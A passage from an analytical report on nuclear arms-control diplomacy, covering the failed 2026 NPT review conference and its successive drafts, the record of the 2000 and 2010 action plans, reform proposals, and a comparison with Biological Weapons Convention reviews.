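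The Russian delegation then demanded last-minute changes to the passages on nuclear safety at Zaporizhzhia. Russia would not accept a text that drew attention to its occupation of the plant, the largest in Europe. Accounts of the failure generally blame Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, said at the time that Russia had blocked the outcome, and Chatham House says Russia acted alone.

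### 2026: five drafts

The 2026 conference opened two months into a war involving two of its participants, the United States and Iran. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and American and Israeli air strikes on 28 February 2026 began a wider conflict. The Associated Press reports that Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons-grade levels and had not let IAEA inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025, though it insists that its programme is civilian. Each side therefore arrived with a serious complaint under the treaty, with the United States accusing Iran of violating its safeguards obligations and Iran accusing the United States of attacking facilities under safeguards.

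Viet had aimed for a short document. It grew slightly at first and then shrank quickly, as the table shows.

| Draft | Circulated | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Zero | 6 May | 13 pages, 107 paragraphs |
| Rev.1 | 13 May | 14 pages |
| Rev.2 | 17 May | 112 paragraphs |
| Rev.3 | Night of 20–21 May | 52 paragraphs |
| Rev.4 | Around midnight, 21–22 May | 8 pages |

The page counts come from Flatoff and Kimball and, for Rev.1, from the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The paragraph counts, which include the preamble, come from Elbahtimy and from another Elbahtimy commentary, *One Day To Go* (2026).

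The document symbols, the reference codes on conference papers, show how many drafts there were. On 21 May Viet presented what he called the "third revised draft" under the symbol CRP.2/Rev.3, according to the United Nations transcript. The next morning he gave the symbol of the last text as CRP.2/Rev.4. Draft Zero and the four revisions make up the five texts that Flatoff and Kimball count, so Viet's total of four left out Draft Zero.

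Elbahtimy and the news website InDepthNews (2026) call the last text CRP.4, and Elbahtimy took the new code as a sign that Viet no longer regarded the text as a mere revision. CRP.4 is evidently the same document as Rev.4, because the deletions Elbahtimy lists match the United Nations' description of Rev.4 and both texts have the same disputed paragraph on Iran in brackets.

### What Viet cut

Viet made the largest cuts in Rev.3, reducing the operative paragraphs, which follow the preamble, from 93 to 45. Under Rev.2, the parties would have regretted the suspension of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, and called on both countries to keep to its limits voluntarily. Viet removed every reference to the treaty. The United States had argued throughout that the old bilateral framework was out of date, while Russia, China and most non-nuclear-weapon states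 thought the two countries with the largest arsenals should act first.

He also softened the passages on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Rev.2 had listed concrete measures, such as keeping weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and exchanging data. In Rev.3 the nuclear-weapon states only had to "explore voluntary measures". He replaced a call to maintain human control over nuclear weapons at all times, and to limit the risks of using AI with them, with a general reference to discussing emerging technologies. He also cut the paragraph expressing "grave concern" about nuclear facilities in Ukraine, but kept a narrower one on the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia.

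On 21 May Viet asked delegates to read the text as a whole and consider whether they could accept each paragraph, not how they might improve it. Consultations continued, and by midnight he had made more cuts. He removed the Zaporizhzhia principles and the paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because of Russian objections. He also dropped a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing a nuclear-weapon state's bombs on an ally's territory, which several West European governments had spent the conference defending. South Korea's delegate complained afterwards that the document could not convey "even a simple message" about North Korea.

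Compared with Draft Zero, the last draft also lacked several demands on the nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations lists, among others:

- language on the urgency of disarmament;
- the principle that permanent extension does not entitle them to keep nuclear weapons permanently;
- criticism of the modernisation and expansion of arsenals;
- a passage on no first use, meaning a promise not to start a nuclear war;
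- a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons.

Other states won one argument, over the test-ban treaty. The United States tried to remove support for the treaty from the text, but a large majority resisted, and the last draft still stressed that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify it.

### The paragraph on Iran

Earlier drafts had discussed at some length the findings that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, the undeclared nuclear material, and the attacks on its facilities. Rev.2 also supported a diplomatic solution. In Rev.3 Viet replaced much of this with a shorter, tougher passage, which ended by emphasising that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Elbahtimy thought at the time that this might be a workable middle ground, since it stopped short of the condemnation some Western and Gulf delegations wanted.

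This did not work, and in Rev.4 the whole paragraph was in square brackets, the only paragraph in the document that was. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the text no longer included a condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks. Viet's economical style may have made the problem worse. A longer text could have criticised both governments, giving each something to gain from it. After the cuts, Iran was the only party to the dispute that the paragraph singled out, so it had little reason to accept it.

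The sentence largely repeated the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons that Iran had made when it joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But the draft named only Iran, although every other non-nuclear-weapon state has made the same promise. The word "never" also went further than the treaty, which allows a party to withdraw. Iran's government could therefore see the sentence as a special restriction imposed by a country that had just bombed it, while the American government could ask why a state with no interest in nuclear weapons would object.

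Viet, who said his goal had been "to make everyone equally unhappy", spent the last day looking for wording that both would accept. UNifeed's *UN / NUCLEAR WEAPONS NON-PROLIFERATION* (2026) records him telling reporters that he had tried changing the text and moving paragraphs around, but had concluded by about 4.30 p.m. that no agreement was possible. When the plenary resumed at around 5 p.m., he announced that he would not table the draft.

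In the closing speeches, the United States and Iran traded the kind of accusations that tabling the draft might have produced. The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4 and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Iran's delegate accused the United States and its allies of using the conference to distort reality, and said their refusal to give up nuclear weapons was itself a violation. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will observes in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) that some delegations thanked Viet for not deepening these divisions with a formal vote of blame. The final document listed by the United Nations covers only the conference's organisation, papers and records.

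### A regional dispute or a refusal to disarm

Goodman concludes from the deadlocks of 2015, 2022 and 2026 that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. His account matches what happened on the last day of each conference. It fits 2022 best, because the governments with the most reason to reject the draft as weak on disarmament were ready to accept it. Without the dispute over Zaporizhzhia, the parties would probably have adopted a final document that year.

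Chatham House and the Arms Control Association, whose magazine published Flatoff and Kimball's report, put more weight on the nuclear-weapon states' resistance to disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball write that in 2026 the five nuclear-weapon states disagreed openly with one another but still worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Chatham House says they forced out language asking them to begin negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", wording that would not commit any government to negotiate.

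This evidence shows convincingly why the draft was weak, but not that the weakness caused the failure. By the last day the nuclear-weapon states had largely got the disarmament section they wanted. The United States said it would have accepted the text, and Russia regretted that Viet had not tabled it. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states had a reason to reject that section, and nobody asked them to decide. The New Agenda Coalition complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility but said that many others had shown a good deal, which suggests that the coalition might reluctantly have let the text through.

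Viet gave some support to both explanations. He called the paragraph on Iran a very important reason for the impasse, but also said it would be inaccurate to claim that everything else was agreed. If he was right, an agreement on Iran would have exposed other objections, perhaps from South Korea or from European states angry about Ukraine. Some of those objections would also have been regional.

The longer record creates another difficulty for the disarmament explanation. Nuclear-weapon states also resisted specific commitments before the 1985, 2000 and 2010 conferences, yet all three reached agreement, so constant reluctance cannot by itself explain why only some conferences fail. The nuclear-weapon states may now expect the other parties to tolerate more reluctance. In 2000 they accepted an undertaking to eliminate their arsenals, but in 2026 they would not accept a call for urgent talks.

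Both explanations probably apply. The dispute over Iran stopped the document, and the weakness of the disarmament section helps to explain why so few governments seem to have fought to save it. Elbahtimy writes that "no one was shedding any metaphorical tears" when it failed. A government will press an ally, or accept an unwelcome sentence, if it thinks the document is worth having, but after Viet's cuts the treaty's traditional supporters had little in the text that they wanted to save.

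Calling these disputes regional can also be misleading. Whether Iran has broken its safeguards obligations, and whether a state may bomb a safeguarded facility, are questions about the treaty itself. The safety of an occupied nuclear plant bears directly on peaceful use. Chatham House argues that a conference run by consensus should not be the main place to judge an active crisis, and the last two failures support this. But a review that left out the most serious alleged violations of its period would be seriously incomplete. In 2010, the conference president recorded that many states were concerned and named nobody, which is one way to keep such a subject in the document without asking the accused to agree.

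An anonymous reference to Iran might not have been enough in 2026, because the American delegation had made Iran its priority from the first day. By the last day delegates were also treating the draft as a package, which is one reason the American attempt to save the section on improving reviews failed. The devices of 1985 and 2010 probably work better if the parties agree on them before the final bargaining starts.

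### Do great-power relations predict the result?

Many commentators assume that review conferences succeed when the major powers are getting on well. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, states that a comprehensive outcome "has historically reflected a positive geopolitical landscape". This is plausible because any major power can block a text, and these powers have more to trade when they are already negotiating.

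Leaving aside the extension conference of 1995, the outcomes of six of the ten ordinary reviews matched the state of relations among the major powers. The parties agreed in 1975 and 2010, when Washington and Moscow were making progress on arms control, and failed to agree in 1980, 2015, 2022 and 2026, when relations among the major powers were poor. Three reviews do not fit this pattern, because the parties agreed in 1985 and 2000 in unfavourable conditions and failed to agree in 1990 as the Cold War was ending. The 2005 conference is hard to classify because accounts describe both a tense international climate and a widespread expectation of success.

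On this rough count, relations among the major powers correctly predict six or seven of the ten results, while predicting failure every time would have been right about six times. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and classifying relations in a given year as good or bad takes some judgement, but the record gives little support to the claim that friendly relations are necessary or sufficient for success.

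The 2000 conference is less of an exception than it seems. India and Pakistan, whose nuclear tests had worsened the mood, are outside the treaty and could not block an agreement. NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo had damaged relations with Russia and China, but relations were far less hostile than in the early 1980s.

In 1985, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union were opponents in almost every other respect and still cooperated to get a declaration. Both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they kept that interest apart from their rivalry. Chatham House thinks today's major powers increasingly prefer bilateral leverage to collective rules. If so, a conference's outcome depends less on how well they get on than on whether they value the treaty enough to protect it from their other quarrels. This explains more of the record but is hard to forecast with,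 because governments may not reveal their priorities until the last week of a conference. In 2022, observers who judged by the international climate expected little and were surprised by how close the parties came to agreement.

Both conferences also had to deal with an attack on a safeguarded nuclear facility. This was easier in 1985 because Israel, which had bombed the Iraqi reactor, was not a party to the treaty and could not block the declaration. In 2026 the United States was one of the attackers, and it and Iran both took part in the conference and could each withhold consensus.

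## What the reviews have changed, and proposals to reform them

In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 they agreed on 64 actions covering all three pillars of the treaty. Researchers outside government later checked how far states had carried them out. Their findings are the best evidence on whether an agreed document changes what governments do.

### The thirteen steps

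*NPT 2000* (Johnson, 2000) describes the steps as a plan of action for keeping the nuclear-weapon states' 1995 promise of "systematic and progressive efforts". The table lists the main steps.

| Commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force (step 1) | Nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, are still holding it up |
| Stop nuclear tests until then (step 2) | None of the five has announced a test since 1996, though the United States accuses Russia and China of secret ones |
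| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, within five years (step 3) | Negotiations have not begun |
| Eliminate nuclear arsenals, with no deadline (step 6) | All five states keep their arsenals, and China's is growing |
| Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences and cut American and Russian forces further (step 7) | The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and New START expired in February 2026 |
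| Complete a scheme for the IAEA to verify surplus American and Russian weapons material (step 8) | Work ended in 2002 before the scheme took effect |
| Cut arsenals unilaterally, be more open about them and lower alert levels (step 9) | The United States, Britain and France announced cuts, but by 2008 China and Russia had released no more information |
| Report regularly on disarmament (step 12) | Few states did so before 2010 |

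*Grading Progress on 13 Steps Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Squassoni, 2009) assesses each nuclear-weapon state's record from 2000 to 2008 and finds that the states had taken some steps but had much more to do. The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, gives no overall score. Anyone can check whether a treaty is in force, but deciding whether a government has reduced the role of nuclear weapons in its policy takes judgement. Most of the steps also needed action by all five states, and some governments used others' inaction as an excuse.

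Governments did best on the steps they could take alone, such as unilateral cuts and the halt to testing. Steps that required a vote in parliament or another government's signature mostly failed. The 2000 agreement may have helped sustain the cuts and the testing halt, but it didn't start them. All five nuclear-weapon states had stopped testing by 1996, and the cuts continued a trend that began when the Cold War ended.

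### The 64 actions

The opening lines of the 2010 plan describe it as "building upon" the steps of 2000 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions*, 2010). Much of the disarmament section repeated those steps, including the promises to ratify the test-ban treaty and to start talks on fissile material. The non-proliferation section urged states to accept more safeguards, and the section on nuclear energy encouraged cooperation and safety. The plan's time limits, which CNDP's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017) calls mild, mostly concerned reporting and a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone.

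*The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) rated every action in the plan shortly before the 2015 conference. Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for disarmament, produced the report with Swiss government funding.

| Part of the plan | Actions | Making progress | Limited progress | No concrete progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
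| Non-proliferation | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 64 | 28 | 21 | 15 |

(Their text counts 23 non-proliferation actions, but their ratings add up to 24, as do the actions numbered 23 to 46.)

The best rating meant only that states were making progress and carrying out the action, so even 28 out of 64 overstates how much they had finished. The researchers relied on public information and got few replies from governments. They also had to grade actions worded with verbs such as "encourage" and "facilitate", which set no standard for success. *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan* (Mukhatzhanova, 2013) also found that progress on the disarmament section "remains very limited", which matters because a campaign group might mark the nuclear-weapon states harshly.

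Judging by the comments on each action, four of the five good ratings on disarmament were for supporting the test-ban treaty without ratifying it, for example by refraining from tests or building its monitoring system. The fifth was for closing plants that made material for bombs. Most of the nuclear-weapon states had already done this, and Gandenberger and colleagues note that these states took no specific steps on it after 2010.

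The United States and Russia ratified New START, as called for in the plan, but they had signed it in April 2010, before the conference opened. Four of the five arsenals kept shrinking, mostly because governments dismantled warheads that were in storage or no longer operational. All five governments were also modernising their weapons or planning to. They met several times to discuss their commitments and put much of their effort into a glossary of nuclear terms, which was not part of the plan.

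The non-nuclear-weapon states did more on disarmament, though they had no arsenals to give up. They organised new conferences and a working group at the United Nations, which the nuclear-weapon states mostly avoided and called a distraction. But although the plan asked all parties to report regularly, only seven non-nuclear-weapon states had done so after three preparatory sessions.

The Middle East conference that the 2010 agreement promised for 2012 did not take place, and the organisers set no new date. The news agency Pressenza recalled that some states had qualified their support within days of the agreement. Egypt's delegation walked out of the 2013 preparatory session, the first walkout in the treaty's history. It said it could not keep agreeing to outcomes that nobody carried out while others expected it to honour the concessions it had made in return.

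### Safeguards, reports and humanitarian language

The non-proliferation actions got better ratings partly because the parties had asked less of themselves. According to Gandenberger and colleagues, the parties had mainly agreed to "stay the course". Several improvements also had other causes. President Obama's nuclear security summits began in April 2010, a month before the parties adopted the plan, and the 2011 Fukushima accident did far more than any NPT text to make governments work on nuclear safety.

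The additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, allows a rough test of the 2010 conference's plan. The conference encouraged all states to adopt one. By the 2010 review's own count, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 102 states were already applying a protocol, thirteen years after the IAEA approved the model text. In the following five years, 23 more states brought protocols into force, for a total of 124. The rate therefore fell from about eight states a year before the plan to about five a year after it. The most willing states had probably joined early, so the slower rate doesn't show that the appeal was useless, but there is no sign that it sped up adoption.

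The nuclear-weapon states' national reports are better evidence that the reviews have had an effect. The 2010 plan asked the five states to report in 2014 and encouraged them to agree on a standard form. All five met the deadline, using common headings, and the United Nations set up a public website for the reports. The states probably would not have done this together in that year without the plan. But the reports contained few new facts, and their contents varied too much for readers to compare one state with another.

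The 2010 text also contributed to a push for a ban on nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-weapon states did not want. In it, the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Sixteen governments took up this theme in a joint statement in 2012, and by late 2014 a similar statement had 155 supporters. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the subject in 2013 and 2014. At the last conference, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting nuclear weapons, and forty states had endorsed the pledge by February 2015. Supporters of a ban negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017.

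The sentence in the 2010 document was only one cause of that treaty. Many governments were already frustrated about disarmament, and the Red Cross and a new generation of campaigners had taken up the cause. The sentence gave them wording that every nuclear-weapon state had not blocked, which made it hard to dismiss the subject as unrelated to the NPT. The campaign would probably have started without it, but with less official support.

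The failure of 2015 helped the campaign too. The draft that the parties did not adopt had recommended a General Assembly working group on legal measures for disarmament. The lawyer John Burroughs told reporters that governments could pursue the idea anyway, according to Common Dreams (2015). The Assembly set up a group later that year, and in 2016 the group recommended the negotiations that led to the prohibition treaty. Salisbury CND's *Advancing no-first-use in the wake of the ‘failed’ NPT Review Conference* suggests that the UN conference on a Middle East zone also came about despite the 2015 failure and "possibly because of" it. In both cases, governments that could not get a decision by consensus moved to a forum where they could win a vote.

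### What followed agreement and failure

If agreed documents strengthened the treaty, the years after an agreement should look better than the years after a failure. They don't.

| Conference | Result | Some events before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | No agreement | South Africa, China and France joined the treaty. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it |
| 1995 | Package of decisions | Brazil joined. India and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty, tested weapons in 1998 |
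| 2000 | Agreed | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| 2005 | No agreement | North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006 |
| 2010 | Agreed | More states accepted additional protocols. North Korea tested again in 2013 |
| 2015 | No agreement | Iran accepted limits and wider inspections two months later, but the United States left that deal in 2018 |
| 2022 | No agreement | The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. New START expired in 2026 |

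Some of the treaty's most important members joined after the 1990 review conference failed, and its only withdrawal, by North Korea, came less than three years after the successful conference of 2000. Neither conference caused these changes. South Africa joined because it had given up its weapons and was changing its system of government, and North Korea had been in dispute with the IAEA for a decade before it withdrew.

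The treaty's membership rose from 178 states in 1995 to 191, so few countries are left to join. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than analysts in the 1960s feared, according to Chatham House. North Korea is the only one of the nine that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and then built nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors keep working after a failed conference, because each state's safeguards agreement is a separate legal commitment. Iranian politicians have repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty, but they usually cite sanctions or attacks on their country.

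Eleven conferences are too few to prove that agreement helps the treaty or that failure is harmless. Nine remain if we leave out 1995 and also 2026, whose consequences have barely begun. Four of those nine reached agreement. Suppose that four of the nine periods after them were good for the treaty. Even if the conferences had no effect, three or more of those good periods would follow an agreement by chance one time in six (21 of the 126 possible arrangements).

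Even with a larger sample, it would be hard to tell what the reviews caused. In 2010 better relations between the United States and Russia made both New START and an NPT agreement easier, so progress after an agreement may come from the conditions that made the agreement possible. Some effects may also take decades to appear, and by then later conferences will have had effects of their own.

### Does failure matter?

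Henrik Salander, a Swedish disarmament diplomat, argued after the 2015 conference that there was little correlation between the agreed documents and what happened next. Hartwell and Spilman take up his argument and find no clear relationship between consensus and progress. They note that carrying out a promise often depends on a few governments, which may work through other forums, and that ideas from failed conferences can be useful later. They use an example from Robert Einhorn, a former American official, that proposals made in 1990 informed the additional protocol. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 was probably a stronger cause, but the earlier proposals did give negotiators ideas to draw on, which supports their case.

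Elbahtimy calls it "self-soothing" to say that the treaty does not need an agreed outcome. In his view, a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its members' continued effort. He thinks three failures in a row show that its members no longer agree on what this treaty is for. Flatoff and Kimball quote a blunter assessment from Viet, who called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

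Salander asked whether states carry out agreed texts, while Elbahtimy asks whether they still respect the treaty, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. The monitoring supports Salander on disarmament. Evidence for Elbahtimy's claim is harder to find, because a treaty can lose authority for years before any state leaves. Attendance may be one sign. In 2000, 158 of 187 parties (84%) came to the conference, compared with about 130 of 191 (68%) in 2026. Tight budgets could explain some of the drop, but a government that thought the conference important would probably still pay to send someone.

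According to Hartwell and Spilman, Einhorn criticizes delegates for putting most of their effort into a single document that any state can block, and argues that a weak consensus text can do damage by hiding disagreement over disarmament. He does see value in an agreement specific enough to serve as a benchmark. The record of 2010 supports this view, because the nuclear-weapon states were asked to report in 2014 and did so. The Middle East conference also had a date but never took place, which suggests that deadlines work better when the states concerned have little objection to complying.

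Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation in 2026, said that Russia was not making a tragedy of the latest failure, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). He pointed out that the treaty remained in force and that all its members had reaffirmed their commitment to it and agreed to start another review cycle. These points are true, but Russia blocked the 2022 document and helped block the reforms proposed in 2026, so its government has an interest in describing failure as harmless.

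Kimball (2026) says in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but do little to follow through, and that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Ankit Panda is somewhat more hopeful in *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), calling the treaty "not broken, but bent". He thinks growing discord among Russia, the United States and China is the main reason for the run of failures, and is reassured that members still treat the treaty as essential sixteen years after their last agreement.

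In *Ditch the NPT* (2021), the political scientists Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer make the most radical proposal, that non-nuclear-weapon states should leave the NPT and support the prohibition treaty instead. They argue that the NPT has failed to deliver disarmament and lends legitimacy to the five recognised arsenals. No government has followed their advice. Leaving would give these states back the leverage they gave up in 1995. It would also be very risky, because the prohibition treaty has far fewer members and a neighbour might not believe that a departing government wanted only to promote disarmament.

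### Proposals to reform the reviews

The parties have been discussing reform for most of the past decade and have agreed on very little. In 2022 they created a working group to recommend ways to make the reviews more effective, efficient, transparent and accountable, with better coordination and continuity. The group worked under the conference's own rules of procedure, so in practice every recommendation needed consensus, the same requirement that had produced the deadlock it was meant to solve. It met in 2023, but the parties did not agree on any recommendations, as the European Leadership Network's *Preparing for the 2026 Review Conference* notes.

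The most substantial proposal was that the nuclear-weapon states discuss their national reports with the other parties. Gandenberger and colleagues had complained in 2015 that the NPT had no formal mechanism to monitor promises and report the results to the next conference. A regular discussion would partly fill that gap, since delegates could ask why a report left something out.

Viet included this proposal in his 2026 drafts but weakened it as the conference went on. According to Elbahtimy's comparison, the earlier drafts required the five nuclear-weapon states to present their reports in interactive plenary sessions in every review cycle. The last draft covered only the next cycle, dropped the phrase "interactive discussion" and moved the presentations to a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded international organisations and campaign groups. Flatoff and Kimball describe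 what remained as "structured, in-person discussions". That would still have been useful, but it was lost with the rest of the document, and the attempt to rescue it on the last day failed.

A nuclear-weapon state can answer questions about its own report without anyone's permission. Hartwell and Spilman suggest that groups of willing states could make commitments without waiting for the others. The United States, Britain and France did something like this on 21 May 2026, when they issued a joint statement supporting measures to build confidence in the monitoring of nuclear tests. But Russia and China, the states whose testing the American government says it is worried about, had no part in it.

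The Dutch-led proposal would have dropped one of the three preparatory sessions, saving two weeks of meetings and allowing the next conference to meet in 2030. Delegates almost never agree on anything substantive at these sessions, so they would have lost little negotiating time, but they would have had one fewer chance to question the nuclear-weapon states. Elbahtimy was surprised that the sponsors formally put the proposal forward, since basic consultations would have shown them that it lacked support.

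After the deadlocks over Ukraine and Iran, Goodman and Chatham House want to keep regional disputes from dominating the conferences. One way would be to leave such disputes to other bodies. The 2010 conference said that states worried about a safeguards breach should take their evidence to the IAEA, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The conference could then limit its final text to general principles, as it did on non-compliance in 2010.

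But delegates would have to agree on which disputes count as regional. Arab governments regard the 1995 Middle East resolution as part of the deal that made the treaty permanent, so they would see its removal as another broken promise. A state accused of cheating, or a nuclear-weapon state that had attacked a safeguarded plant, would also welcome a rule that kept its name out of the text. Referring such cases to the Security Council would help little, because all five nuclear-weapon states have a veto there.

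Hartwell and Spilman therefore prefer to vary the form of the outcome. The parties could adopt a short declaration by consensus and attach a record of the proposals that did not win full support, or they could take separate decisions on single issues. They warn that some governments would see a list of who supported what as an attempt to shame them. Delegates would also need to plan for such an outcome early. In 2026, the attempt to agree on the reforms separately came only on the last day.

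Monitoring can improve without a decision by the parties. BASIC, the think tank that published Hartwell and Spilman's paper, is developing a tool called the NPT Monitor, which will use one standard method to monitor both the treaty's obligations and commitments such as the 64 actions. The first version will cover only the nuclear-weapon states.

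## How reviews work in other treaties

When an NPT review conference fails, the parties have no other regular meeting that can make decisions. Parties to other treaties have alternatives. The table compares four weapons treaties with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Latest review | What continues between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2022: agreed, and set up a working group | Yearly meetings with little power and a small support unit |
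| Chemical Weapons Convention | 2023: no agreed report | An inspectorate, an executive council and a yearly conference that can vote |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 2026: agreed on more talks about autonomous weapons, but did not review the treaty's implementation | Existing protocols, yearly meetings and expert talks |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2026: agreed declaration | Meetings of the parties, normally every two years |
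| Montreal Protocol | Expert assessments at least every four years, with no separate review conference | Yearly meetings that can tighten limits |

### Biological weapons: the breakdown of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate or executive council, so its parties have used review conferences to make up for this. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year on matters such as high-security laboratories. At a special conference in 1994, they set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol on verification.

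The United States rejected the group's draft in July 2001. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, argued that it would have given states with secret programmes "a stamp of approval". When the fifth review conference opened in Geneva that November, most other governments still hoped to save something from the talks.

*Left in Limbo* (Rissanen 2002) follows the conference day by day. On the first day, Bolton accused six countries, four of them parties to the convention, of running biological weapons programmes. The next three weeks were calmer. By noon on the second-last day, delegates had fully agreed on the preamble and five of the convention's fifteen articles, and on the last day they seemed to be getting closer to agreement on how to describe suspected violations.

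With less than two hours left, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in exchange for annual meetings. These meetings could set up expert groups, but the groups could not negotiate. The United States had not warned even its closest allies. European Union delegates were reportedly so angry that they boycotted a meeting of the Western group. The 91 parties present suspended the conference for a year to avoid an outright failure.

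The US government said nobody should have been surprised, because its views on the group had been known for months. That was true, but it made the proposal so late that other governments had no time to bargain over it.

*BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues* (Boyd, 2002) reports that the United States wanted the resumed conference only to agree to meet again in 2006. If others raised more, it would name countries it believed were cheating and call again for an end to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The conference's president, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed three annual meetings on fixed topics that did not include verification. The parties accepted his plan in November 2002, but even after the year's delay they did not adopt a final declaration, and the Ad Hoc Group has not met since.

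The topics for the annual meetings were national laws and laboratory security, responses to suspicious outbreaks, and codes of conduct for scientists. The Arms Control Association pointed out that these topics drew heavily on American proposals. The meetings could reach conclusions only by consensus. Tóth's plan gave the parties a reason to keep meeting, but the United States, which had broken up the conference, largely set the terms.

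### The support unit and the working group

In 2006 the parties to the Bioweapons Convention renewed their annual meetings for another four years. They also completed their first article-by-article review since 1996 and created an Implementation Support Unit. UN Geneva's *Sixth Review Conference on Bioweapons Convention Concludes Session* (2006) describes a staff of three full-time employees for a treaty that then had 155 parties. The staff would help with administration and process the yearly information exchanges, but they had no power to inspect anyone. The conference's president, Masood Khan of Pakistan, still called the unit perhaps the most historic result, because the parties had spent many years debating the need for institutional support.

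The annual meetings of 2007 to 2010 were meant to "discuss and promote common understanding". Larger decisions still had to wait for the next review, so a proposal that missed one conference could be delayed by five years. Such delays are the main drawback of relying on reviews to run a treaty.

At the ninth review, in 2022, the parties created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided, later said that the main achievement was breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock". The parties also wanted two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to support international cooperation, and asked the group to recommend how to set them up. At the 2001 conference, Britain had proposed a scientific advisory panel that would meet at least once a year, and a quarter of a century later the parties are still working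 out the details of that idea.

The working group of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decides by consensus. It had planned to adopt a final report in December 2025 but failed to do so, and added a session in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, describes how the chair marked text green if delegates had agreed to it in a formal meeting and yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. On the first day of the August 2026 session, delegates refused to agree formally to some of the yellow paragraphs. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, asked what the point was of sending people to informal consultations.

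By the end of that session, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure is less reassuring than it looks. It measures the amount of text and not its difficulty, and even the green paragraphs bind nobody unless the parties accept the whole report. Among the issues still open in August were:

- how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment;
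- whether the new bodies should take their decisions by consensus;
- what powers the annual meeting of the parties should have over them.

Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions, though in August the United States was alone in objecting to several points, such as accepting money from donors that are not parties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out exports as deeply contested. Some states want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon.

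A drafting slip can last for years. In August, delegates argued over the word "biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. The 2011 review conference had encouraged states to provide information on cooperation "at least biannually", and the 2016 conference repeated the phrase. Delegates checked the other five official languages and found that all of them meant every two years.

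The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The parties' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the tenth review conference, due in 2027. Meyer has warned that unless the 2027 conference can put some of the group's recommendations into effect at once, the parties may have to wait for the eleventh review, in 2032.

Bencini thought agreement was possible in December but said that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie expects many governments would then be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. A few delegates have begun to ask whether to move the work to another forum, perhaps the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. But diplomats often make their last concessions only when time is about to run out, so the unfinished report does not prove the talks will fail.

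Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past fifty years, even though the Biological Weapons Convention has weak institutions. Guthrie gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because such weapons are difficult to control once released and many governments may not have wanted them anyway.

### Chemical weapons: failed reviews and successful votes

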